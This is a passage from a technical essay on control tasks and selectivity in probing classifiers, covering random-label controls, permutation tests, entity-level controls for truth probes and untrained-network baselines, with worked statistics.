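The unrestricted MLP beats the unrestricted linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by more than 21 points on the random tags, where it comes close to the ceiling. Its small advantage on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo holds part-of-speech information that only a nonlinear probe can read. The linear probe also memorises many of the random tags. Its 71.2% accuracy on them is far above chance, so using a linear probe does not avoid the problem.

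The linear probe's control score of 71.2 measures how accurate the probe can be when only word identity helps. The probe trained on real tags may rely on word identity less, so it doesn't follow that 71.2 of its 97.2 points come from memorising. Still, word identity is enough to predict most tags. In *Pareto Probing*, a table that looks up each word's tag from the training data is 86% accurate for English, using a coarser set of tags.

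Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined the two. If so, this is a small example of a probe computing an answer that the network had not represented.

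The results for dependency edges are less favourable to simple probes. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words using weighted products of their activations, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for the version with dropout.) The MLP reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Its 3.3-point lead over the bilinear probe on the real task is too large to dismiss, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. In such cases they would consider using an MLP and restricting it until it becomes more selective.

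### Which restrictions raised selectivity

Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for raising selectivity in tagging. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the MLP's accuracy fell by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang concluded that commonly used probes, with hundreds of hidden units or more, were much larger than the task required.

Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tagging. They tried about 10% and 1% of the data, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate label for every word. For dependency edges, however, using less data noticeably lowered accuracy on the real task. Weight decay helped on both tasks, but only at certain strengths that were hard to guess in advance.

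Dropout was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time. It sets a random part of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step, so that the probe cannot depend too heavily on any of them. For the tagging MLP, it slightly increased accuracy on the random tags. Dropout mainly reduces how much a probe fits the quirks of individual training examples, but the control labels follow a rule that holds in every sentence, so a method that improves performance on new data may help with the control task as much as with the real one. The bilinear probe was an exception, and dropout made it considerably more selective.

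Early stopping had little effect on tagging either, though it helped the MLPs on dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang cut training from 100,000 steps (about 40 passes through the data) to as few as 1,500 (less than one pass). Common words probably occur often enough for a probe to learn their labels even in 1,500 steps.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, later tried more than 10,000 probe settings on a multilingual version of BERT, in English, French and Spanish. They too found that smaller probes were generally better and that a little weight decay helped. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including newer ones such as Llama-3.1-8B, for the base form of a word and for grammatical features such as tense and number. Linear probes were still more selective on average than MLPs with 64 hidden units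 on both tasks, although the MLPs predicted the base form more accurately.

### The reversal between ELMo's two layers

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang got the same result with the linear probe, which was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But the probe's selectivity rose from 26.0 on the first layer to 31.4 on the second, because its accuracy on the random tags dropped more, from 71.2% to 65.2%. The MLP showed the same pattern, and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 8.8.

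The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can recognise individual words more easily there. This may explain the first layer's small lead in tagging, in which case the second layer could represent parts of speech just as well or better. Hewitt writes in the essay that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the tagging experiment with a larger MLP and added layer 0, where each word's vector does not yet depend on the rest of the sentence. Control accuracy was 96.3% at layer 0, 91.9% at the first layer and 89.4% at the second. The near-ceiling result at layer 0 is expected, because word identity is easiest to read there. Real accuracy at layer 0 was only 93.7%, so selectivity was negative. Without context, the MLP could not distinguish "run" as a noun from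 "run" as a verb, a distinction the control task does not require.

### Whether memorising is a fault

Pimentel and colleagues recommend, on information-theoretic grounds, using the most accurate probe available, and they object to rewarding probes for being bad at memorising. They point out that people learn a language partly by memorising its words, and they see no clear reason to penalise a probe for doing the same. They also consider the control task unnatural. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, and the best possible solution to that task is a lookup table with no learned weights.

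The objection about memorising does not distinguish what the language model has memorised from what the probe has memorised. A language model that has memorised the parts of speech of thousands of words has learned something about English, and a probe that reads this from the activations is working as intended. If the probe instead learns the same facts from its own labels, we learn nothing about the model. Random tags separate the two cases because only the probe can have memorised them. The lookup table is not a flaw either, because it makes the ceiling easy to calculate.

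Their point about ambiguity is stronger. The control task removes the ambiguity of the real task, so it can be easier, as it was at ELMo's layer 0. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every stage of training in two Pythia models when they probed for the length of a word's grammatical link and the word's depth in the sentence structure. Both depend more on context than on the word itself. Accuracy on the real tasks still improved steadily as the models trained, while control accuracy barely changed. Negative selectivity in these cases means that word identity is easier for a probe to read than sentence structure, not that the models lack information about structure.

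Selectivity can also be misleadingly low when the real label depends mainly on the word. Li and Subramani found that linear probes predicted a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers of English models, but with selectivity close to zero. A word's form usually determines its base form, so the real task can mostly be done with a lookup table. Li and Subramani take the low selectivity to mean that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy, but one would expect it whether or not the network groups "walk" with "walked".

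Pimentel and colleagues are right that nobody should choose a probe for its selectivity alone. *Pareto Probing*, which shares several authors with their earlier paper, shows that when simplicity is the only aim, the best input for tagging probes is a code that records only which word it is, ahead of BERT's activations. The paper recommends plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping the probes for which no alternative is both simpler and more accurate. In the ELMo experiment, the MLP with 10 hidden units looks attractive by this standard, because it can memorise far less with almost no loss of accuracy.

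### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Control accuracy depends on the network's activations as well as the probe, even though the network cannot have learned the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) showed this by giving the same control task to probes on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and on a copy of it with random weights. The MLP's control accuracy fell from 69.6% on the trained network to 45.7% on the random one, and that of logistic regression fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. The probes had the same designs on both networks, so the difference must come from the activations.

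They discovered this because two of their results conflicted. Their method trains vectors placed in front of the text, which prompt the network itself to produce the tag without a separate classifier. On trained GPT-2 its selectivity was 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for logistic regression, which would make it the worst of the three. But by the test on the random network, their method learned the least on its own. It tagged only 13.1% of words correctly, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP tagged 47.9% correctly.

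This means that selectivity doesn't measure probe capacity alone, but Hewitt and Liang's use of it mostly still holds. They already assumed that control accuracy varies with the activations when they compared ELMo's layers, and Hewitt's essay defines selectivity for a given family of probes on a given representation. Comparing a selectivity of 25 on one network with 40 on another requires each network's accuracy on both the real task and the control task, because the second network may represent the property better or may only make words harder to recognise.

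Zhu and Rudzicz offer a more formal defence of selectivity, using the probe's average loss in place of accuracy. With $T$ for the real label, $C$ for the control label and $R$ for the activation, the loss on each task consists of the uncertainty that remains given the activation and a penalty $D$ for how imperfectly the probe fits. The difference in loss is therefore

$$L_C - L_T = \big[H(C\mid R) + D_C\big] - \big[H(T\mid R) + D_T\big].$$

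A probe can reach a low loss on the real task because the activation is informative, which makes $H(T\mid R)$ small, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes $D_T$ small. Unlike Pimentel and colleagues, Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that this distinction is valid.

Their derivation then assumes that the control labels are independent of the activation. This is false for labels that depend on the word, since an MLP on ELMo predicts them with 93% accuracy. But the formula is useful without this assumption. If the activation identifies the sentence and the word's position in it, it determines the control label, and also the real label wherever the sentence determines that. Both uncertainties are then zero, and only $D_C - D_T$ remains. Measured by loss, selectivity is then how much worse the probe fits an arbitrary rule about words than it fits the real labels. It is therefore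 a relative measure of ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues wanted someone to define.

Across thousands of probe settings, Zhu and Rudzicz found a rank correlation of only 0.13 in English, and 0.06 in French and Spanish, between selectivity measured by accuracy and selectivity measured by loss. A researcher who picks the most selective probe by accuracy could therefore easily pick a different one by loss. Zhu and Rudzicz use these figures as a baseline to argue that selectivity agrees well with a rival criterion from Pimentel and colleagues, with which it correlates at 0.09 to 0.16, but all of these correlations are weak.

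### Where selectivity is still useful

Selectivity is most informative when several probes are trained on the same activations and score about equally well on the real task. The more selective probe is then the better choice because its score is less likely to depend on memorised labels. Selectivity can also cast doubt on a small gain from a larger probe, such as the MLP's 0.1-point gain on ELMo, or suggest another explanation for a small difference between layers. In each case, the real and control scores should be reported alongside selectivity.

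*Conditional probing* (2021), a later paper by Hewitt and others, tests more directly whether an activation adds anything to word identity. It compares a probe given only a baseline, such as a vector for the word by itself, with a probe given both the baseline and the activation. Any improvement must come from information that the baseline does not supply in usable form. Training one probe on the baseline and another on the activation, then subtracting their scores, can miss this information. If the baseline is enough to classify one half of the cases and the activation is enough to classify the other half, the two scores are equal, although the two inputs together would be enough to classify every case.

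A control task only tests whether a probe can memorise outputs for the types that the researcher chose. If those types are words, it cannot detect a probe that relies on some other regularity. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a check on probes in their 2026 survey, but they go too far in stating that a high value indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

Researchers can choose different types to match the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position a single random label. Another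 shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed. The paper measures selectivity against both controls, as a difference in AUROC. Neither control would reveal a probe that relied on question length.

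## Designing random-label controls for true and false statements

A control task works for part-of-speech tagging because words recur, so *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) could apply it unchanged to new languages. But most true or false statements occur only once in a dataset. If each statement gets a random label, the training labels contain no information about the test labels, and any probe will be right about 50% of the time on held-out statements, however much it can memorise.

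This shuffled-label control is easy to mistake for a control task, which ties each random label to a recurring type. Barez and colleagues omit that rule when they describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each of 191 questions about images a random answer from A to D and attributes any above-chance accuracy to probe capacity. But no question recurs, so probe capacity could not produce above-chance accuracy on held-out questions.

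The random answers in that control are also uniformly distributed, while the real ones are not. Always answering A would match the real answer on 71 of the 191 questions, or 37%, and the random answer on about 25%. A probe that had learned only the most common answer would therefore have a selectivity of 12 points. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by drawing their random tags in roughly the same proportions as the real ones.

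In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval-augmented answering, in which a language model answers a question from documents found by a search. They trained linear probes to predict whether the documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. Each of 2,391 questions appeared once in each condition, and all three versions went into the same part of the data split. Probe accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.332 over 13 of the models, with a standard deviation of 0.013.

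One would expect any probe to score about one third on Huq and colleagues' control, even a lookup table that had memorised the whole training set. With 1,435 test instances, chance alone produces a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23/1435}\approx0.012$, almost exactly the spread they found. The result shows that their pipeline isn't leaking test labels, but it doesn't support their conclusion that the probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate arbitrary classes.

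### What shuffled labels can test

Shuffled labels are still useful for finding mistakes. If a probe does better than chance on them, information has leaked from the test set into training. Braun (2026) writes in *Excess Separability* that the usual causes are how researchers standardise the activations or build the folds. Another cause is choosing the layer by its test score. With the 478 held-out cities statements that Poulis and colleagues use, one layer's accuracy on random labels has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The best of 32 independent layers would reach about 55% by chance, though the real inflation would be smaller because neighbouring layers are not independent.

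Shuffling can also expose a score that depends only on how common the labels are. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested MLP probes on predicting an object's colour from about eight possibilities, and scored a probe as correct if the right colour was among its top ten predictions. On one Llama model the probe scored 0.824 with real labels and 0.882 with control labels. A probe can do well on this measure by ranking the common colour words highly for every input. Without the control, all six models would have counted as successes. Similarly, if 70% of the statements in a dataset are true, a probe that always answers "true" scores 70% with or without shuffling.

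A permutation test uses many shuffles to work out how often chance would produce a score as high as the real one. The researcher permutes the labels, retrains the probe, records its test score and repeats this $B$ times. If $T$ is the real score and $T^{(b)}$ the score from the $b$-th permutation, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T\}}{1+B}.$$

With 999 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. When a researcher tries several layers, each $T^{(b)}$ should be the best score across those layers, so that the random labels have as many chances at a high score as the real ones.

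Retraining matters because some of the chance variation comes from fitting the probe. Braun compared two tests on simulated data with no real difference, using a threshold that should give at most 5% false alarms. A test that kept the fitted probe and resampled only the test items gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of runs. Permuting the labels and refitting kept the rate between 2% and 2.5%. Refitting takes little compute for ridge regression, a linear probe trained with a squared-error loss and a penalty on large weights. Its held-out predictions are $\hat u = \Pi y$, where the matrix $\Pi$ depends on the activations and the folds but not on the labels $y$, so one can compute $\Pi$ once and multiply it by each new set of labels.

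A small p-value means only that the labels and the activations are related, which can be of little value. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) gives an example. Yen asked a language model to break biographies containing a deliberately altered year into separate claims. The model sometimes copied the altered year and sometimes restored the original. A linear probe trained on a different dataset, about conflicts between a text and a model's memory, separated 108 restored claims from 62 copied ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. A permutation test over 21 layers gave a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest possible for that test.

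Yen then scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions. At that layer, 95% of them had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only under some ways of drawing them. If the labels were random instead, a fixed direction would have an AUROC between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of cases. The two tests give different results because the random directions are scored on the real labels, and a random direction can easily separate two groups that differ along prominent directions of the activations. For a truth probe, a permutation test can therefore show that true and false statements have different activations, but not that training found a special direction.

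### One coin flip for each city

To measure memorising, a control task for truth must attach its random labels to something that recurs across statements. In the cities dataset, the city is the obvious choice. Together, cities and neg_cities contain four statements about Chicago: that it is in the United States, that it is in Canada, and the negation of each. In an entity-level control task, all four get the same label, chosen by a coin flip, and every other city gets its own flip. A probe can then learn Chicago's label from some of the statements and apply it to the rest.

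The highest possible score depends on the split. Suppose each city has $k$ statements and a random share $q$ of all statements goes into the test set. The chance that none of a test statement's $k-1$ companions is in the training set is about $q^{k-1}$, and the probe then has to guess. The ceiling is therefore

$$A_{\max} = 1 - \tfrac12\,q^{\,k-1}.$$

With four statements per city and an 80/20 split, a test statement's city also appears in the training set with probability $1-0.2^3 = 0.992$, so the ceiling is 0.996. With cities alone, where each city has only two statements, the ceiling is 0.9, or 0.85 with the 70/30 split that Poulis and colleagues use. If the test set contains only cities absent from the training set, the ceiling is 0.5, and the control is no more informative than shuffled labels.

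No published study appears to have run an entity-level control task on true and false statements, but we can partly predict the result. The task would give each of the 748 cities one arbitrary label, and LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions. Because there are fewer cities than dimensions, Cover's theorem implies that an unregularized linear probe could fit any labeling of the cities' average activations, provided those averages are in general position.

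Even the mass-mean probe could memorise many of the labels. Suppose each city adds its own random vector to the activation, all of the same length and spread evenly over $d$ dimensions. With $n$ cities, half of them labelled heads, the mass-mean direction is

$$\theta = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the vector for city $j$ and $s_j$ is $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. When the probe scores a statement about city $c$, the term for that city pushes the score the right way and the other $n-1$ terms add noise. The ratio of signal to noise is about $\sqrt{d/(n-1)}$. For 748 cities and 5,120 dimensions the ratio is 2.6, which corresponds to about 99.5% accuracy. If the city vectors spread over only 500 dimensions, accuracy would be about 79%. Real activations are messier than this, but the estimate suggests that a linear truth probe could easily have a high control score.

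A high control score would not mean that the probe memorises cities when it learns truth. With the real labels, each city has as many true statements as false ones, so the city alone doesn't predict the label. If all of a city's statements are in the training set, its vector appears equally in both class means and cancels out of $\theta$. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses the same balance in a much larger dataset, drawn from 37 kinds of fact in Wikidata5M, a collection of facts about named entities. Each subject has one true and one false statement, identical except for the last part.

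With such data, the control score measures only how many arbitrary facts the probe can attach to cities, not how much of its real score comes from memorising. If some entities appeared mostly in true statements, memorising entities would raise the real score, and a high control score would be a direct warning that this may have happened.

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, as Li and colleagues found for words, so a low control score has two possible explanations. The probe may be too simple to memorise 748 labels, or the activation at the full stop may contain little information about which city the sentence mentioned. Running the control at the last token of the city's name distinguishes these explanations. All the statements about Chicago begin with the same words up to that token, and the model attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so their activations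 there are identical. The test items are therefore exact copies of training items, and the control score depends almost entirely on what the probe can fit.

### Labels by city, by country or by pair

A coin flip can also set one label for each country that the statements name, or for each combination of city and country, and each choice measures a different kind of memorising.

| One random label for each | Ceiling on cities and neg_cities, 80/20 split | What a high control score would reveal | When this memorising could raise the real score |
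|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.996 | The probe can recognise the city and recall a label for it | Some cities appear mostly in true statements |
| Stated country | Close to 1 | The probe can recognise the country and recall a label for it | Some countries appear mostly in true statements |
| City-country pair | 0.9 | The probe can recall a label for each individual claim | The same claim appears in training and test |
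| Statement | 0.5 | The pipeline has a leak, or the result is a fluke | Exact copies of a statement appear in both sets |

Country labels are the easiest to memorise, because there are fewer countries than cities and most of them appear in many statements. Holding out cities lowers the maximum possible accuracy only a little, since a new city is usually in a country the probe has already seen. But a few countries account for a large share of the statements. If the coin flip for China gives heads, heads may be well over half of all the labels, and a probe could score above 50% by always answering heads. The control should therefore repeat the random assignment many times and report, next to each result, the score for always giving the most common label.

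Assigning a random label to each city-country pair comes closest to testing the memorising that could help a probe on the real task. The city and country together determine whether an affirmative statement is true, so a probe that has learned the truth value for "Chicago, Canada" can classify that claim correctly whenever it recurs. In the cities dataset alone, each pair occurs once, so the control is the same as shuffling the labels. Adding neg_cities makes each pair occur twice, but with opposite truth values, so a probe that recalled the pair and ignored "not" would get the real task wrong. Paraphrases are a better source of repetition, because a second wording such as "Chicago is a city in Canada" repeats the pair without changing its truth value.

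### Shuffling within groups

Assigning each type a label by coin flip measures what a probe could memorise about that type. A different control shuffles the real labels only among examples that share a suspected cue, which measures how much that shortcut could contribute to the real score.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the study of activations from written reasoning, uses both controls. The suspected cue is position in the reasoning. The table gives average AUROCs over 25 tasks, with selectivity in brackets.

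| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 (0.221) | 0.552 (0.284) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 (0.197) | 0.532 (0.263) |

When every position has its own random label, position determines the label, and the score measures how well a linear probe can recognise positions. Shuffling labels within each position keeps that position's actual success rate, which is a much weaker cue. The AUROC of 0.552 is therefore the better estimate of how well the LLaMA probe could have done from position alone. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 25 tasks on both models, though on Causal Judgement the Qwen probe had an AUROC of only 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042.

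When a word predicts the label in a truth dataset, the control labels need to be shuffled within groups defined by that word. Suppose a chemistry dataset has 100 statements containing "solid", of which 80 are true, and 100 containing "liquid" or "gas", of which 20 are true. Shuffling within each group keeps the number of true labels in that group but breaks every other connection with truth. A probe that detects only the word would score 80% on both the real and the shuffled labels. If the truth probe scored 85%, its selectivity would be only 5 points. Shuffling over the whole dataset would put the control at 50% and raise the selectivity to 35 points, most of which would come from the word.

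A within-group shuffle should therefore be compared with the score achievable from the cue alone, which may be well above uniform chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this idea to sequences whose labels change from one position to the next. Its control gives each sequence all the labels from another sequence, in order, which preserves how common each label is at each position. In a task based on the six ways to arrange three objects, the control averaged between 0.175 and 0.179. The score from position alone is 0.177, slightly above the one in six expected from uniform guessing.

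Within-group shuffles also work when researchers test a probe on a new topic. Entity-level controls do not, because a random label assigned to Chicago has no meaning in a dataset of Spanish words. For this reason, the study of written reasoning kept only the within-position shuffle when it tested probes across tasks. The control probes had average AUROCs of 0.518 and 0.507, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

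### Scores below chance in paired data

Matching each true statement with a false one protects against probes that memorise cities, but splitting the statements at random can separate the two statements in a pair. If "Chicago is in the United States" is in the training set and "Chicago is in Canada" is in the test set, a probe that learns to associate Chicago with "true" will get the test statement wrong. The training and test labels for these separated pairs are anti-correlated, even though the labels are balanced over the whole dataset.

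Suppose a lookup table gives each city its most common training label and guesses when there is a tie or no data. With four statements per city and an 80/20 train/test split, it would score 99.6% on the entity-level control. With the real labels, it would be right only about 16% of the time, because two of the other three statements about the same city have the opposite label to the test statement. For cities alone, the figures are 90% and 10%.

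Yen had this problem with a dataset of paired examples, where the text in one example of each pair conflicted with the model's memory. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 when a random split separated the pairs, and 0.56 when both members of each pair stayed on the same side. The activations contained a little usable information, but the probe had also learned to recognise individual examples, which led it to mislabel their held-out partners when the pairs were separated.

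A truth probe is most likely to score below 50% for this reason when truth is hard to read, as in early layers, because the probe then has little to rely on except the entity. A strong truth signal can hide the problem but doesn't remove it. The same is true of the countries and of any other word that is balanced over the whole dataset. If the training set of a small dataset has too many true statements about India, the test set must have too few.

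Even fully shuffled labels are slightly anti-correlated, because the total number of each label is fixed. With 2,992 balanced labels and 20% held out, a probe that always predicted the more common training label would average about 48.5% accuracy on the test set. A permutation test accounts for this because it compares the real score with the shuffled scores rather than with 50%.

Truth probes can also fall below chance because they have learned a correlate of truth, as when a probe trained on statements about cities ranks true negations below false ones. Splitting the data by city, which keeps each pair in one set, distinguishes the two causes. If the score recovers, separated pairs caused the drop, whereas a score that stays well below 50% suggests a cue that reverses between the training and test statements. Drawing the training and test sets independently, with replacement, would also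 remove the anti-correlation, but some statements would then appear in both sets.

### Whether holding out entities makes a control unnecessary

A probe can't rely on memorised city labels if every city in the test set is new. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, use this argument to justify leaving out control tasks. They trained linear probes to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They argue that memorising the count for a training word such as "apple" wouldn't help a probe on the test set, because the word doesn't appear there. They add that a token's identity doesn't reveal its spelling and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

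The argument is right about whole words, and the ceiling formula is consistent with it. But language models often split a word into several tokens, and the same tokens recur in other words. The number of p's in a word is the sum of the p's in its tokens. A linear probe could therefore learn from its labels how many p's each common token contains and add them up for a word outside its training set, provided the activation encodes which tokens the word had. The probe would then be memorising tokens, which splitting the data by word doesn't prevent. Datta and colleagues also ran probes on single tokens, with no token shared between the sets, and those probes don't have this weakness.

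Truth datasets have the same gap, because holding out cities leaves the countries, the word "not" and fragments such as "San" in both the training and test sets. A probe can memorise that statements ending in a certain country tend to be true, and a country-level control would still have a ceiling near 1. Memorising this gains a probe little on the cities dataset because of how its countries were sampled, but in a dataset without that precaution, splitting by city would not be enough.

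For truth, a split by entity can replace an entity-level control, but only for the held-out entities. The split is more important than the control because it prevents a kind of memorising that the control can only measure. Holding out a broader category prevents more memorising. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect, among other things, whether a character in a story acted intentionally. For the stories they built from templates, they held out one of eight scenario types at a time, so that a probe could not benefit from familiar events or wording. Their shuffled-label control stayed near chance, as expected.

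### A procedure for truth data

The following steps use the cities data as an example, but they apply to any set of statements about named things.

1. **Count what recurs.** For every city, country, city-country pair and common word, work out the share of statements that are true. A type whose share is always 50% cannot raise the real score if the probe memorises it by itself.

2. **Split by city.** Keep all the statements about a city together, including negations and paraphrases. Use only training cities to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights. The score on the unseen cities is the main result.

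3. **Run a permutation test.** Shuffle the labels within each city, repeat the whole procedure including the choice of layer, and record the test score. Do this 999 times and compute the p-value. If the shuffled scores average clearly more than 50% on a balanced test set, look for a leak before going any further.

4. **Shuffle within any uneven type.** If statements naming a certain country are mostly true, shuffle the labels among statements that name the same country and retrain. Report the real score minus this one.

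5. **Measure memorising on a separate split.** Write every statement in two wordings, train on one and test on the other. Every city and every pair then appears in both sets, so the ceiling is 1 for both controls, and true and false statements about a city never end up on opposite sides. Flip one coin per city for the first control and one per pair for the second, with equal numbers of heads and tails. Use the same probe, layer and penalty as for the real labels, and repeat with at least ten sets of coin flips, because a single draw may happen to be easy or hard.

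6. **Compare the scores.** Train a probe on the real labels with the split by wording, and set its score against the one for unseen cities from step 2. A large drop on unseen cities suggests that the probe had memorised individual claims, especially if its pair-level control score is also high. When two probes do equally well on unseen cities, prefer the one with the lower control scores. If the city-level control is near 50% for every probe, repeat it at the last token of the city's name, using a single wording. A high score there means that the probes can memorise the labels but can't easily recognise the city from the full stop.

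## Untrained networks and text-only scores as controls

Control tasks keep the network's activations and replace the labels. Other controls keep the real labels and the probe but replace the activations with something that cannot contain what the network learned, either the activations of an untrained network or a simple description of the text, such as its word counts. If a probe does equally well with the replacement, its original score is not evidence that the network learned anything about truth in training.

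### Part-of-speech probes on untrained encoders

Linguistic probing studies have also used these controls. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time, trained on tasks such as translation or predicting the next word. They also included an untrained LSTM with random weights. They fitted MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units to each network's activations to tag parts of speech in the Penn Treebank. The table gives accuracies in per cent; those for the untrained network are from its first layer.

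| Labelled sentences used | Best trained network | Untrained network | Most common tag of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, the untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one. It also beat a lookup table of each word's most common tag, so the probe was using more than the word itself. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the random activations preserved the identity of neighbouring words, and that the probe memorised which tags go with which combinations of words. They tested this by training probes to predict a neighbouring word from an activation, and the untrained network did better than every trained one.

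With 1% of the labels, the probe had seen far fewer combinations, and its accuracy on the untrained network fell below the lookup table's. The trained networks had clearly learned something more useful than word identity, but this barely affected the probe's accuracy when labels were plentiful.

Tagging was also more accurate from the untrained network's first layer than from its second (93.7% against 90.5%). Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in trained translation models. A difference between layers can therefore come from a network's design. This matters for truth probes because researchers often interpret the layer at which a score rises.

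### Truth probes on a random Llama

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this control to probes for truth. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and recorded its activations at layer 12 for statements about which class an animal belongs to. They chose that layer because true and false statements were furthest apart there in the trained network, relative to the spread within each group. They trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements, including a linear support vector machine, which fits the separating boundary with the widest margin, and tested them on the other 30%.

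| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| MLP | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Mass-mean | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The interpretation of the 0.58 depends on the size of the test set. If half the test statements are true, an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.08 with 50 statements, and 0.58 would be unremarkable. With 500 statements, the standard deviation would be 0.026, and 0.58 would suggest a weak cue in the wording. The gap between the two networks is very large at either size.

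The labels explain why Zhang and Bowman's probes did well on random weights and these probes did not, even though both kinds of random network preserve the words. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe can learn each word's usual tag from its training data. But no word has a usual truth value in a well-balanced truth dataset, and someone who knows nothing about animals cannot tell from the wording whether a new statement about them is true.

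Whether a probe scores at chance on random weights therefore depends on the dataset as much as on the probe. A linear probe on the same random Llama would probably score much higher on larger_than, because it can learn the order of the numbers from the labels alone.

### Which parts of the network to randomise

An "untrained network" can mean several things. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared four alternatives to trained Pythia models:

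- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token, so that even the same word never looks the same twice.

One study used randomised models as controls for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model describes each feature, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model overlapped with those for the randomised models. Only the version with fresh vectors for each token scored close to chance. The randomised models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, so the scores had largely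 reflected whether a model preserved word identity.

Whether an untrained network uses trained word vectors is especially important for truth probes, because trained vectors for "Chicago" and "Canada" may already reflect which places appear together in text. A probe could then score above chance even if all the network's layers are random. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reported good results from an untrained LSTM, partly because the network received trained word vectors and its random weights added a rough code for word position. Running the control with and without trained word vectors would separate what the vectors contribute from what the layers contribute. Another option is to scramble the trained weights, which researchers have also tried on LLaMA-2-13B.

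Networks with fully random weights can score above 0.5, so 0.5 is not always the right baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran one procedure for finding interpretable features on trained and random versions of three models. The random versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68, and the trained ones between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the random versions' scores above 0.5 to similarities between the input vectors, which survive random projections. A trained model that scored 0.70 would be 0.20 above 0.5 but only 0.02 above the highest random score.

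### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A researcher can also leave out the network altogether and predict the labels from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a scale for probe scores. Let $T$ be the label, $I$ the full input and $O$ a restricted description of the input. The floor and the ceiling are the shares of the label's variance that the best possible predictions from $O$ and from $I$ would explain:

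$$\rho_O^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The headroom is the difference, $\Delta = \rho_I^2-\rho_O^2$. If a probe on the activations $H$ scores $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom that it recovers is

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}.$$

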